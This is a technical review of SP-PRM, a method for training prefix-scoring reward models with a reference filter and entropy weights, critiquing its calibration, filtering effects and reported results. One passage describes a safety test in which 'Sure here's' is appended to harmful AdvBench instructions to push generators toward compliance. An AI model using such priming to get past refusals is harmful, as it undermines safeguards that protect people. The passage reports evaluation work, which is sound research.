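The weight jumps when the gap crosses zero. A pair with a gap of +0.01 gets a weight of 1.44 and a pair with a gap of −0.01 gets a weight of zero, although the reference's probability is within a quarter of a percentage point of 50% for both. Tiny and perhaps meaningless differences in the reference's scores therefore determine which near-tied pairs are used to train the student. This matters most for short prefixes, where the gaps tend to be small.

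At the other end, the formula has no upper limit. For large gaps, $H$ is close to $(\Delta+1)e^{-\Delta}$, so the weight grows almost exponentially:

| Reference gap | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $1/H$ | 1.45 | 1.72 | 5.24 | 58 | 2,002 |
| Alternative weight $1 - H/\log 2$ | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

Xie and colleagues list a batch size of 32 for the Gemma student. In such a batch, one pair with a gap of 6 would have more weight than the other 31 pairs combined if each of those had a gap of 1. They don't report the gap sizes in their data, and such cases may be rare.

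The second row of the table shows an alternative, not from the paper, that avoids both problems. It uses the same entropy, but the weight rises smoothly from zero and never exceeds one. Training would still concentrate on confident pairs, and the third pair in the example would get 82% of the total weight, but no single pair could dominate a batch of otherwise confident ones. Xie and colleagues give an intuitive reason for lowering the weight as entropy rises but don't derive the reciprocal, so their argument is equally compatible with other decreasing functions.

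The paper doesn't mention capping the weights or normalising them, for example by dividing them by their average. The missing normalisation probably matters less than the missing cap. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every weight by the same constant changes little. For the same reason, it hardly matters that the paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Base 2 would make every weight 31% smaller, but each pair's share of the total weight would stay the same.

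The missing cap is more serious, and it can also cause a numerical failure. The sample code on the reference model's Hugging Face card loads it in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with no values between about 0.996 and 1. If a program calculates $p$ in this format, every gap above about 6.2 gives a probability of exactly 1. The entropy formula then contains zero times the logarithm of zero, which a computer treats as an invalid number. Even if the program sets that product to zero, $H$ is zero and the weight becomes one divided by zero. A working implementation needs higher precision, a small constant added to $H$, or a cap, and these choices give very different weights to the most extreme pairs. Xie and colleagues link to their code, where anyone reproducing the method can check which of these it uses.

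The weights also depend on the scale of the reference's scores, so two references that rank all prefixes identically can produce different students. Doubling or halving every score leaves the sign of each gap unchanged, so the filter keeps the same pairs. But doubling changes the gaps in the example to 0.2, 2 and 6, with weights of 1.45, 2.74 and 58, and raises the third pair's share of the total weight from 62% to 93%. Halving lowers that share to 42%.

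### When the reference is overconfident

The scale of the scores isn't arbitrary if they are supposed to represent probabilities. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *RewardUQ* describes miscalibration as the gap between a predicted probability and the true or observed one, as *RewardUQ* (2026) puts it for preference predictions generally. For a calibrated reward model,

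$$\Pr\big(\text{people prefer } y^1 \text{ to } y^2 \,\big|\, \sigma(r(x,y^1) - r(x,y^2)) = p\big) = p$$

If a reward model is calibrated, people should agree with its ranking on 95% of pairs with a score gap of 3. Doubling its scores would raise the predicted agreement on these pairs to 99.8% without making its rankings more accurate.

The entropy weight is calculated from the reference model's stated confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate. If people agree with the reference on only 75% of the pairs with a gap of 3, the entropy is 0.562, so the weight should be 1.78, not 5.24. The formula is especially sensitive to errors near certainty. Raising the confidence from 50% to 75% adds only 0.34 to the weight, but raising it from 95% to 99% increases the weight from 5.0 to 17.9.

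Errors of this size are plausible. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured how well reward models are calibrated. They took each pair in both orders and used the predicted probability that the first response wins as the confidence. They note that the overall error is the same if the confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, as it is in SP-PRM. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, a set of machine-labelled comparisons, confidence differed from accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. Randomly flipping 30% of the training labels reduced the error to 9 points, because the noise pulled the model's probabilities towards 50%. Yet the models they trained on UltraFeedback with this much noise kept at least 93% of their best accuracy. Label noise can therefore shrink a reference model's score gaps a lot while changing its rankings much less, which would alter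 SP-PRM's weights more than its filter.

Choosing an accurate reference model helps with calibration, but not reliably. On a recent benchmark, the best-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, but *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found the relationship imperfect. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 27 percentage points for a general language model with 70% accuracy on a standard test of reward models, and 5 points for a specially trained reward model with 91% accuracy.

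All of these measurements use full responses, whereas SP-PRM needs calibration on prefixes. Its reference never trained on prefixes, and Rashid and colleagues proved that training only on full responses doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, reports that its reward models were well calibrated (slightly less so on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data), but cautions against trusting the probabilities for text unlike the training data or for scores outside the range checked. The same caution applies to SP-PRM, because a response that stops after 15 tokens isn't much like the data its reference was trained on.

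The reference model may also have trained on some of the comparisons that SP-PRM cuts into prefixes. Models tend to be more confident on examples they have already seen, so if the reference has learned a crowd worker's mistake, the mislabeled pairs can pass the filter with large weights. The reference made only one pass over its training data, which limits this effect.

A simple correction would be to rescale the gaps before calculating the entropy. *WildReward* (2026) rescales gaps for a different purpose, fitting two numbers $a$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(a\Delta + b)$ matches how often its reward model is right. When these were fitted on half of a benchmark, the average error on the other half was 2.76 percentage points. With $a = 0.37$ and $b = 0$, a gap of 3 corresponds to a probability of 75%, and the three weights in the example become 1.44, 1.48 and 1.78. The third pair's share of the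 total weight falls from 62% to 38%, not far above the 33% it would have if all three were weighted equally.

If the reference is this overconfident, most of the effect of a calibrated version of SP-PRM would come from the filter. The accuracy figures also suggest this. RM-Gemma-7B ranks 72% of full helpfulness pairs correctly, and a confidence of 72% gives a weight of only 1.69, against a minimum of 1.44. A calibrated model can still be far more confident about some pairs than others, but it can't be nearly certain about most of them if it ranks only 72% correctly.

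To fit $a$ for prefixes, engineers would need some human judgements of prefixes to measure how often the reference ranks them correctly. If they used the inherited labels instead, they would be calibrating the reference to predict which full response wins.

### What the student can learn from the remaining pairs

The filter keeps a pair only when the reference's ranking matches the label, so the student never trains on a pair that the reference ranks against the label. This changes what the student learns, an effect the paper doesn't discuss.

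Suppose two openings, A and B, occur in many responses, and the response starting with A wins 60% of the comparisons. A student trained on all the inherited labels would learn a score gap of about 0.4 in favour of A, which corresponds to a 60% probability that A wins. The reference gives each opening a single score, so it ranks them the same way in every comparison. If it scores A higher, the filter removes the 40% of comparisons that B won. All the remaining labels favour A, so the student can always reduce its loss by making the gap larger. If the reference scores B higher, the filter removes the 60% that A won, and the student learns the wrong order from the rest. More data doesn't help in either case, because the reference filters it the same way.

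The student's gaps therefore no longer estimate win rates, although they did in Rashid and colleagues' analysis. Their growth is limited because training makes only one pass over the data with a small learning rate, and the same parameters score all texts. But the gaps probably still overstate the student's confidence. This is harmless for a search that only picks the highest-scoring chunk, but it matters more for ARGS, which adds the reward to the language model's own rating, so larger gaps give the reward more influence.

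The student may still learn something that the reference's scores don't already contain, such as a better balance between features the reference already uses. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one response has a friendlier opening and the other a more accurate one. The reference scores the friendlier opening higher in 50 pairs and the more accurate one higher in the other 50. In both groups, the response with the more accurate opening wins 80% of the time. The filter keeps 10 pairs from the first group and 40 from the second. Accuracy wins in 80% of the remaining pairs, whereas the reference scored it higher in only half of the original pairs. A student trained on the remaining pairs may give accuracy more weight than the reference does, even though none of those pairs contradicts the reference.

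This works only if the student generalises across the two groups. If it can detect what made the reference score friendliness higher in the first group, it can fit all 50 remaining pairs by copying the reference exactly. Copying may still improve the student, since the reference is the larger and more accurate of the two Gemma models, but then the labels do little except select the examples.

The filter can remove every pair that teaches a particular lesson. In the grape example, suppose the reference gives the two openings the scores used earlier, −0.5 for the response that ends well and 0.5 for the one that ends badly. The gap is −1, so SP-PRM discards the pair. Pairs cut later, after the better response has advised calling a vet, will probably pass the filter, but a search guided by the reference would already have dropped that response by then. The early pair is the one that could have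 taught the student to keep it. If the reference consistently scores hesitant or awkward openings too low, the filter removes every pair in which such an opening led to the better response, and the student never learns that a response can recover from one.

Using the reference to preserve agreement with human judgement has a drawback. Whenever the reference and the label disagree, SP-PRM follows the reference, whether the label is random or a good forecast.

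Such disagreements are common. The filter would discard about 40% of pairs of prefixes five to 50 tokens long if the reference matched the inherited labels about as often as the outcome models Xie and colleagues tested. Even on full responses to requests for help, a reference with 72% accuracy would contradict 28% of the labels. Xie and colleagues don't report how many pairs their filter removed.

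The filter also misses errors that the labels and the reference share, such as a bias towards lists and emojis. If a worker preferred a response for its formatting and the reference scores its prefix higher for the same reason, the pair stays in the training data. If the reference's bias is strong, the pair also gets a large weight.

How much the reference adds depends on how its rankings differ from the student's. If the reference were identical to the student before training, the filter would keep only pairs that the student already ranked correctly, and training could correct other rankings only through generalisation. A reference with different training data would let through some pairs that the student gets wrong. The two Gemma models share their training data, and their accuracy on the helpfulness test differs by four percentage points. The paper doesn't report how many prefix pairs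 they rank differently, and this number can't be inferred from the accuracy gap.

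## What the experiments with the reference model found

Xie and colleagues tested SP-PRM on dialogue, safety, summarisation and mathematics, and presented the results in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. For each task, they ran several kinds of search with an existing outcome reward model, trained that model with SP-PRM, and repeated the searches. The students had 0.3 to 3 billion parameters. The language models that generated the text were all from Meta's Llama 3 family and had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

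| Task | Test set | Student | Generators | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | HH-RLHF | RM-Gemma-2B | 3B, 8B | GPT-4's preference |
| Safety | AdvBench (harmful instructions) | RM-Gemma-2B | 1B, 3B | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Summarisation | TL;DR (Reddit posts) | DeBERTa-v3-large | 1B, 3B | ROUGE-L (overlap with a human summary) |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (school word problems) | Llama-3.2-3B reward model | 1B, 3B | Share of solutions judged correct |

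They name the reference only for dialogue, where it is RM-Gemma-7B.

The search methods select text in units ranging from single tokens to whole responses. ARGS chooses among 30 candidate tokens at each position. Chunk search keeps the best eight texts at each step and extends them by 30 tokens, while token search extends them by one. CARDS ends a segment where the language model becomes uncertain about the next token, and replaces the segment if the reward is too low. Best-of-N chooses among whole responses, with 16 or 64 candidates in most tasks.

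Xie and colleagues also trained a student without the reference, but only for dialogue. It learned from all the inherited labels, weighted equally. This ablation (removing a component to see what it contributes) provides nearly all the direct evidence that training for score consistency alone does harm.

### Win rates in dialogue

GPT-4 compared each response found by search with one the same generator wrote without search. The win-or-tie rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 judged the response found by search at least as good, so 50% means the search made no difference.

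| Search | 3B: original | 3B: with reference | 3B: without | 8B: original | 8B: with reference | 8B: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 56.33 | 57.00 | 46.00 | 52.67 | 55.33 | 47.67 |
| Token search | 61.67 | 62.33 | 56.00 | 59.00 | 61.33 | 57.33 |
| Chunk search | 68.00 | 74.33 | 64.67 | 66.00 | 70.33 | 62.00 |
| CARDS | 62.33 | 66.33 | 66.67 | 65.67 | 67.33 | 64.33 |
| Best-of-16 | 69.00 | 67.00 | 64.33 | 67.33 | 71.33 | 65.00 |
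| Best-of-64 | 71.67 | 77.67 | 67.00 | 70.33 | 75.00 | 66.00 |

With the 8B generator and chunk search, the original outcome reward model, before training, reaches 66.00%. Training on inherited labels alone lowers this to 62.00%, while training with the reference raises it to 70.33%. The order is the same with best-of-64, where the original model reaches 70.33%, the model trained without the reference 66.00%, and the model trained with it 75.00%.

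The student trained without the reference does worse than the original model in eleven of the twelve comparisons, which is evidence for a trade-off. If Xie and colleagues had compared only the two students, the results could have meant that the training helped without the reference and helped more with it. With ARGS, the rates for the student without the reference fall below 50%, so the search does no better than ordinary generation and may do slightly worse. The average over all twelve comparisons is 64.2% for the original, 60.6% for the student without the reference and 67.1% for the student with it.

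Both exceptions involve the 3B generator. With CARDS, the student scores 66.33% with the reference and 66.67% without it, both above the original's 62.33%, so the inherited labels seem to help on their own here. With best-of-16, SP-PRM lowers the rate from 69.00% to 67.00%, although the student without the reference does even worse.

The results for best-of-N are harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. Best-of-N only scores finished responses, so better prefix scores should help it little. Yet SP-PRM raises its win rate by 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the 2.8 points for the searches that score unfinished text. Removing the reference model also lowers the win rate by similar amounts on average, 4.0 points for best-of-N and 3.4 for the other searches.

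Both kinds of training therefore seem to change how the student judges complete responses. This fits the claim that the loss comes from noisy inherited labels damaging the model's judgement more generally. The gain has a simpler possible explanation than score consistency. The reference is a larger and more accurate reward model than the student, so the student may have learned to judge better by training on examples the reference selected. Running the searches with the reference itself and training a student to copy the reference's scores without any human labels could separate these explanations, but Xie and colleagues report neither test.

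### Repetition

Removing the reference also made the text more repetitive. Xie and colleagues measure diversity by dividing the number of different word sequences in a response by the total number, separately for sequences of two, three and four words, and multiplying the three ratios. With token search, diversity for the 3B generator was 0.88 with the reference and 0.78 without it. For the 8B generator, it was 0.87 and 0.77. If the three ratios were equal, about 4% of the sequences in a response would be repeats at 0.88, and about 8% at 0.78. The original models scored 0.86 and 0.82, so the student without the reference was more repetitive than the model it started from.

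In one example, the prompt asked how to make scrambled eggs with tomatoes. Guided by the student with the reference, ARGS produced a short, normal recipe. Guided by the other student, it produced a recipe that ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

One would expect this from a reward model that has learned to give particular words high scores whatever the context. Large score gaps can push ARGS towards unnatural text, but noisy labels should make a student's gaps smaller, so the size of the scores probably doesn't explain it. Still, this is a single example that the researchers chose, and a diversity of 0.78 is far from that recipe's level, so most replies without the reference must have been much less broken.

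### Safety, mathematics and summaries

On AdvBench, Xie and colleagues added "Sure here's" after each harmful instruction to encourage the generator to comply. Without any search, the attack succeeded 58.4% of the time on the 1B generator and 48.6% on the 3B one. Chunk search with the original reward model reduced these rates to 42.8% and 35.6%, and chunk search with SP-PRM reduced them to 40.1% and 33.2%. With best-of-64, switching from the original reward model to SP-PRM lowered the rate from 41.4% to 38.2% on the 1B generator and from 34.2% to 31.5% on the 3B one.

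SP-PRM lowered the attack success rate in all twelve comparisons, but most of the protection came from the search itself. Xie and colleagues write that their approach reduces attack success by 20% compared to the base methods, but the reductions they report are 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, or 3% to 8% of the original rate. They also describe AdvBench as 500 instructions, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.2%, but one reported rate is 52.1%. They may have averaged several runs or used a different number of prompts.

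The mathematics results show larger gains:

| Search | 1B: original | 1B: SP-PRM | 3B: original | 3B: SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | – | 61.5% | – |
| ARGS | 45.5% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| Chunk search | 57.5% | 61.0% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Best-of-8 | 50.5% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

ARGS with the original reward model does much worse than no search. SP-PRM recovers most of the loss but is still slightly worse than no search. This makes sense if the original model scores half-finished calculations poorly and the training improves those scores. The 10.5-point gain with best-of-8 is less convincing, because the original model's result of 50.5% is strangely low. It is below the result with no search and 13 points below best-of-16 with the same reward model.

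The best-of-16 result is also in some doubt. Xie and colleagues give 72.5% for the 3B generator in their table but 69.5% in their discussion. The original scored 70.5%, so SP-PRM helped only if the table is right. GPT-4 also judged whether each solution was correct, using a prompt that contained the problem and the solution but no answer key. It had to reject a solution with an error in any step, so these percentages aren't the usual GSM8K accuracy, which depends only on the final answer.

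In summarisation, SP-PRM raised ROUGE-L for both generators with every search, for example from 0.3152 to 0.3283 with chunk search and the 1B generator. But for every search, with and without SP-PRM, the 3B generator scores exactly 0.0504 more than the 1B generator. All twelve differences are identical, although the searches are very different and the generators differ by 0.0511 without search. Separate measurements would almost never produce this. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, which could come from an error in preparing the table. The ROUGE-L figures deserve little weight until someone reruns the experiment.

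### Average reward

Xie and colleagues also report the average reward of the generated responses, and count its increase as a benefit of SP-PRM. They calculate it with the reward models used in decoding, so a high score may only mean that the search found text that those models score highly.

It isn't clear whether the average rewards for the original and the student are on the same scale. If the original scored the responses chosen by both, the student's average could not be higher when choosing from the same candidates, because in best-of-N the original picks the candidate it scores highest. The dialogue results fit this. With best-of-64 and the 3B generator, SP-PRM lowers the average reward from 3.26 to 3.04 while the GPT-4 win rate rises from 71.67% to 77.67%. In mathematics, however, it raises the average reward for best-of-8 from −2.35 to 0.28 with the 1B generator, which is very unlikely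 if the original did the scoring. If the student scored its own choices, the increase may reflect only a change in the scale of the scores.

Xie and colleagues say that average reward in dialogue increased by 15% to 25%. In their table, the increases over the original reward model are between 1% and 10% for the searches that score unfinished text, and the reward decreases for best-of-N. Their main claim is that GPT-4 evaluation scores improved by 3.6% to 10.3% across all tasks, but they don't explain how they calculated this range. The individual comparisons vary more widely, from a relative loss of 2.9% (best-of-16 in dialogue) to a gain of 20.8% (best-of-8 in mathematics).

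### How much could be chance

All 36 win rates in the dialogue table are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that Xie and colleagues used 300 prompts. A rate near 67% then has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the errors of two such rates are independent, the difference between the rates has a standard error of about 3.8 points and would have to be at least about 7.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

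| Comparison | Average difference | Same direction | Individually significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reference against without | +6.5 points | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| With reference against original | +2.9 points | 11 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Without reference against original | −3.6 points | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

So the difference between the two students is fairly secure. The claims that one is better than the original and the other is worse depend on the pattern across searches. The two exceptions to that pattern are well within the noise, and the gap between 66.33% and 66.67% is a difference of one prompt.

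This test is probably too strict. If every search answered the same 300 prompts, difficult prompts would affect both rates and some of the error would cancel. For example, if GPT-4's verdict changed on a quarter of the prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points. Calculating the actual standard error would require the verdict on each prompt, which Xie and colleagues don't give.

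All twelve comparisons depend on the same two students, so confirming results in eleven of them are weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be. Training another pair on the data in a different random order could shift all twelve results together, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

Xie and colleagues also trained another student with the reference but cut the responses at every token instead of at random points. With the 8B generator, this student beat the original by only 0.7 points on average and did worse with ARGS and CARDS, while the student with random cuts beat the original by 3.3 points. They beat the student trained without the reference by 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The advantage over the original therefore depends heavily on where the responses are cut, more so than the advantage over unfiltered training.

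GPT-4's biases are another source of error, and no people judged any of the responses. Xie and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ignore the length and order of the answers, but they don't report swapping the order to check whether it affected the scores. Length may also have affected them. In one published example, a man doesn't want to go out to help his girlfriend with a flat tyre. ARGS with the original model produced a 25-word reply that agreed with him, which GPT-4 scored 4 out of 10. SP-PRM produced a 68-word reply that urged him to help, which scored 8. The longer reply is arguably better advice, but without average lengths for the whole test, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from longer answers.

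### What the ablation leaves open

The student trained without the reference lacks both the filter and the weights, so the ablation can't show which of them matters. Training a student with the filter but equal weights would separate their effects. If that student did as well as one trained with the full method, engineers could drop the weights and avoid their sensitivity to an overconfident reference.

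The two students may also have trained on different amounts of data. Xie and colleagues don't state whether their 291,371 training samples for dialogue include the pairs that the filter removed. If the filter removed 40%, the student without the reference may have trained on about 1.7 times as many pairs, each with a possibly misleading label. Training a student after discarding the same number of pairs at random would show whether it matters which pairs the reference filters out, or whether less training on prefixes is enough to limit the damage.

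The experiments also don't measure both sides of the trade-off. If Xie and colleagues are right, a student trained without the reference should match the inherited labels more often, and human judgement less often, than one trained with it. But they report label agreement only for students trained with the reference. At five tokens, these students all match more than 55% of the labels, close to the 57% reported for existing outcome models. At 50 tokens, they match about 65% (64.7% for the largest student), compared with 60% for the existing models.

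That is a modest improvement for a method meant mainly to make scores consistent. It looks somewhat better given that the realistic maximum is about 75%, since 64.7% is about 59% of the way from guessing to that maximum, up from 40% before training. The theorem about greedy search can't explain the higher win rates, because it applies only when scores are completely consistent.

The experiments give no rate of agreement with human judgement for any trained student, with or without the reference. The win rates are only indirect evidence of agreement, since they also depend on the generator and the search. A student could lead to better final responses by predicting more accurately how a text will end, while agreeing less with people about the prefix it is scoring.

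### Independent evidence

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of SP-PRM and no later study that compares it directly with other methods.

The nearest independent test, Rashid and colleagues' earlier work, suggests the opposite. They also started from an existing reward model and trained it on prefixes with inherited labels, but without a reference model. On TL;DR summaries, GPT-4 preferred their results to those of ARGS 73% of the time. On HH-RLHF, it preferred theirs 49% of the time and ARGS 40%, with 11% ties. Human judges also favoured their method over ARGS on UltraFeedback. Average reward on the summaries, measured with a separate model that hadn't guided the search, rose from 1.57 to 2.36.

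The conflict is weaker for dialogue, the only task on which Xie and colleagues ran their ablation. If GPT-4 judged the same 100 responses that Rashid and colleagues used for average reward, a lead of 49% to 40% is only about one standard error. Rashid and colleagues' method also samples each token at random from the adjusted probabilities, whereas Xie and colleagues' version of ARGS always takes the best one. The greedy version of Rashid and colleagues' method had the same average reward as ARGS on dialogue.

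The number of prefixes taken from each comparison may matter more. Rashid and colleagues used about 1.5 per comparison for dialogue and 2 for summaries, and found no further gain in going from 2 to 3. Xie and colleagues took a fifth of the dataset, and their figures imply about 9 per comparison if they used the full version of HH-RLHF (about 161,000 training comparisons). Their student without the reference was therefore trained on each inherited label many more times, so it had more chances to memorise the noise. Part of the harm they attribute to inherited labels may come from this reuse. Taking fewer prefixes from more comparisons might avoid that harm without a reference, but neither group tested this.

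*Adaptive Blockwise Search*, published in October 2025, also covers HH-RLHF and GSM8K but doesn't use SP-PRM as a baseline. Its method keeps the reward model unchanged and draws more candidates for the early blocks of a response and fewer for the later ones. On HH-RLHF, it beat best-of-30 with all eight generators tested, using the same amount of computation. With Llama-3.1-8B, its win rate over ordinary generation was 78.00%, compared with 68.67% for best-of-30. The win rates aren't directly comparable with Xie and colleagues' because the generators and the judge (GPT-4.1) differ, but a DeBERTa reward model with no further training evidently scored prefixes well enough to produce this gain.

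## Selecting preference data by agreement between models

SP-PRM keeps a prefix pair only if the reference reward model agrees with the pair's inherited label. Other methods also keep examples on which two imperfect sources agree, but they work with complete responses or steps of mathematical solutions. They aim for correct labels, not score consistency across prefixes. Their evaluations include some tests that SP-PRM lacks, including a human check of the labels a filter kept and rejected.

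### When agreement improves the labels

A labeller here is anything that picks the better of two responses, such as a crowd worker, a reward model, or a language model instructed to judge (an LLM judge). Suppose labeller A is right on 60% of pairs, labeller B is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are wrong, so a filter that keeps the pairs they agree on keeps 42% + 12% = 54% of the data. Of the labels it keeps, 42/54 = 78% are right, which is eight points better than B alone, but the filter discards 46% of the pairs.

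Now suppose that both models are wrong on 25% of pairs, while their individual accuracies stay the same. Then only A is wrong on 15%, only B is wrong on 5%, and both are right on the remaining 55%. The filter keeps 80% of the pairs, but only 55/80 ≈ 69% of the labels on those pairs are right. Engineers would do better to label every pair with B alone, which is right 70% of the time.

With accuracies $a$ and $b$, and a share $e$ of pairs on which both labellers are wrong, the general formulas are

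$$\text{share kept} = a + b - 1 + 2e, \qquad \text{share of kept labels that are right} = \frac{a+b-1+e}{a+b-1+2e}$$

For accuracies of 60% and 70%, they give:

| Both wrong together | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 12% (independent errors) | 54% | 78% |
| 20% | 70% | 71% |
| 22.5% | 75% | 70% |
| 25% | 80% | 69% |
| 30% (the maximum) | 90% | 67% |

When two labellers' accuracies are fixed, the labels they agree on are less accurate the more often they agree. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how accurate those labels are, because two independent labellers with 89% accuracy also agree on about 80% of pairs, and nearly 99% of the labels they agree on are right. Telling the two cases apart requires checking a sample of the pairs.

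The effect of A on the odds that B's label is right makes the condition clearer:

$$\text{odds after A agrees} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{A agrees} \mid \text{B is right})}{\Pr(\text{A agrees} \mid \text{B is wrong})}$$

The fraction on the right is 60%/40% when errors are independent, so agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5. With the shared errors above, the fraction is 79%/83%, so agreement slightly lowers the odds. A labeller with 60% accuracy can therefore be a useful check on a better one if it makes different mistakes.

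Even a filter that improves the labels changes the mix of examples. Labellers disagree more on close or contested pairs, so the filter tends to remove them, but a reward model may need those pairs to learn fine distinctions.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If each question had three wrong options, independent guesses would match a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

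Combining models from different companies may only partly solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, but also between more accurate models, which engineers would most want as labellers. For LLM judges on preference data, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. It proposes a filter, CorrFilter, that discounts agreement between judges whose errors are correlated, so an example with many redundant votes ranks lower than it would by vote count alone.

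Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with commercial "decision models" and found correlated errors across the two types. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. This doesn't necessarily mean the judges made the same mistakes, because the human raters may have followed conventions that no one had written down for the judges. Either way, a filter based on agreement between the judges would keep labels that those raters would reject.

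### A filter trained on verified labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI started with 40 million public preference pairs, over 99% of which contained prompts or responses written by language models. They had people verify a small part of the data and then trained a filter on that part.

Fewer than 20 annotators verified pairs over about nine months. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Fewer than 500,000 pairs were fully verified. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, the nine-month total would be about 80,000 to 120,000.

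The curation has two stages. The first consists of eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. Train a reward model on labels from LLM judges, and test it on the human-verified pairs.
2. Find unverified pairs that resemble those it got wrong or was unsure about, up to eight for each.
3. Have several LLM judges label these pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts.

This stage produces about a million labelled pairs and two reward models. Liu and colleagues train the "best" reward model on the LLM judges' labels and select it by its accuracy on the human-verified pairs. They train the "gold" reward model only on the human-verified pairs.

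The second stage applies these models to tens of millions of other pairs, without further human work. A pair passes the main check if the gold model and either the best reward model or the LLM judges agree with its original label. Requiring the gold model's agreement is sensible because the best reward model learned from the judges' labels and probably shares some of their errors. In a majority vote, the best reward model and the judges could override the gold model.

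About 5 million pairs passed this check, so most of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset seem to have come through a less strict route. That route keeps any pair whose label agrees with the best reward model and sends the rest to the LLM judges.

Liu and colleagues also tried flipping the labels that failed their filter, so that the rejected response became the preferred one. To check whether the filter was reliable enough for this, they had people judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. The version they tested kept a label only if both reward models agreed with it.

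| Reward model used as the filter | Human agreement on kept pairs | Human agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold together | 86% | 92% |

When the older 8B model was the filter, people agreed with the original label on 43% of the pairs it rejected. Discarding those pairs would lose many good labels, and flipping them would be hardly better than flipping at random. When the best and gold models were used together, only 8% of the flips were mistakes.

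Combining the two older models gave no improvement over the better one. Both came from Skywork's previous series, so they probably share errors. As a rough estimate, if 60% of the original labels were right (an assumed figure), two filters with the same individual results but independent errors would have raised accuracy on kept pairs to about 79%, instead of 71%. The same calculation gives about 93% for the best and gold models, which reached 86%, so their errors overlap too. Most of their combined accuracy came from the gold model, since adding the best reward model gained only two points on kept pairs and four on flipped ones.

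Liu and colleagues don't report the sample sizes behind these figures or who the judges were. If the judges followed the same instructions as the annotators, high agreement could partly mean that the gold model had learned the team's conventions. The instructions specified which qualities to look for in each response, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. Annotators also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on.

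The check still suggests that a model trained only on verified labels, like the gold model, would be a better reference for SP-PRM than the one in its dialogue experiments, which was trained partly on crowd workers' labels. Neither model was trained on prefixes, though.

### What human verification added

Liu and colleagues tested what the curation contributed by repeating parts of it with components missing. They measured each resulting reward model by its average score on several benchmarks, most of which test whether the model ranks the better response higher.

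More data did not help without curation. In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, a model trained on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set. A model trained on all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9, compared with 69.4 for the best single dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the early version, beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

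Filtering the data with LLM judges, without human guidance, raised the average by only 0.1 points in the first round, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the LLM judges similar human-verified examples added 0.9 points.

However, the benefit depended on how carefully people worked. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. Adding a description of the task and of the qualities to look for raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2. Annotators without LLM tools matched 81% of the verified labels on objective pairs and 76% on subjective ones. LLM judges with human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%, while judges without human guidance matched 75% and 63%.

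A longer test compared the full first stage with a version that used only the best reward model and LLM judges as filters. After eight rounds, the averages were:

| Training data | Rejected pairs left out | Rejected pairs flipped and added |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 | – |
| Best reward model and LLM judges only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Filtering with human guidance gained seven points, while filtering with models alone gained about two. Flipping added four points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, lowering the score in six of the eight unguided rounds. This would be expected if models without guidance are often wrong about the labels they reject.

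The model-only version, which Liu and colleagues describe as having no human annotation, used the best reward model from their main experiment, and they had selected that model with human-verified labels. A version with no human input at all would probably have done worse.

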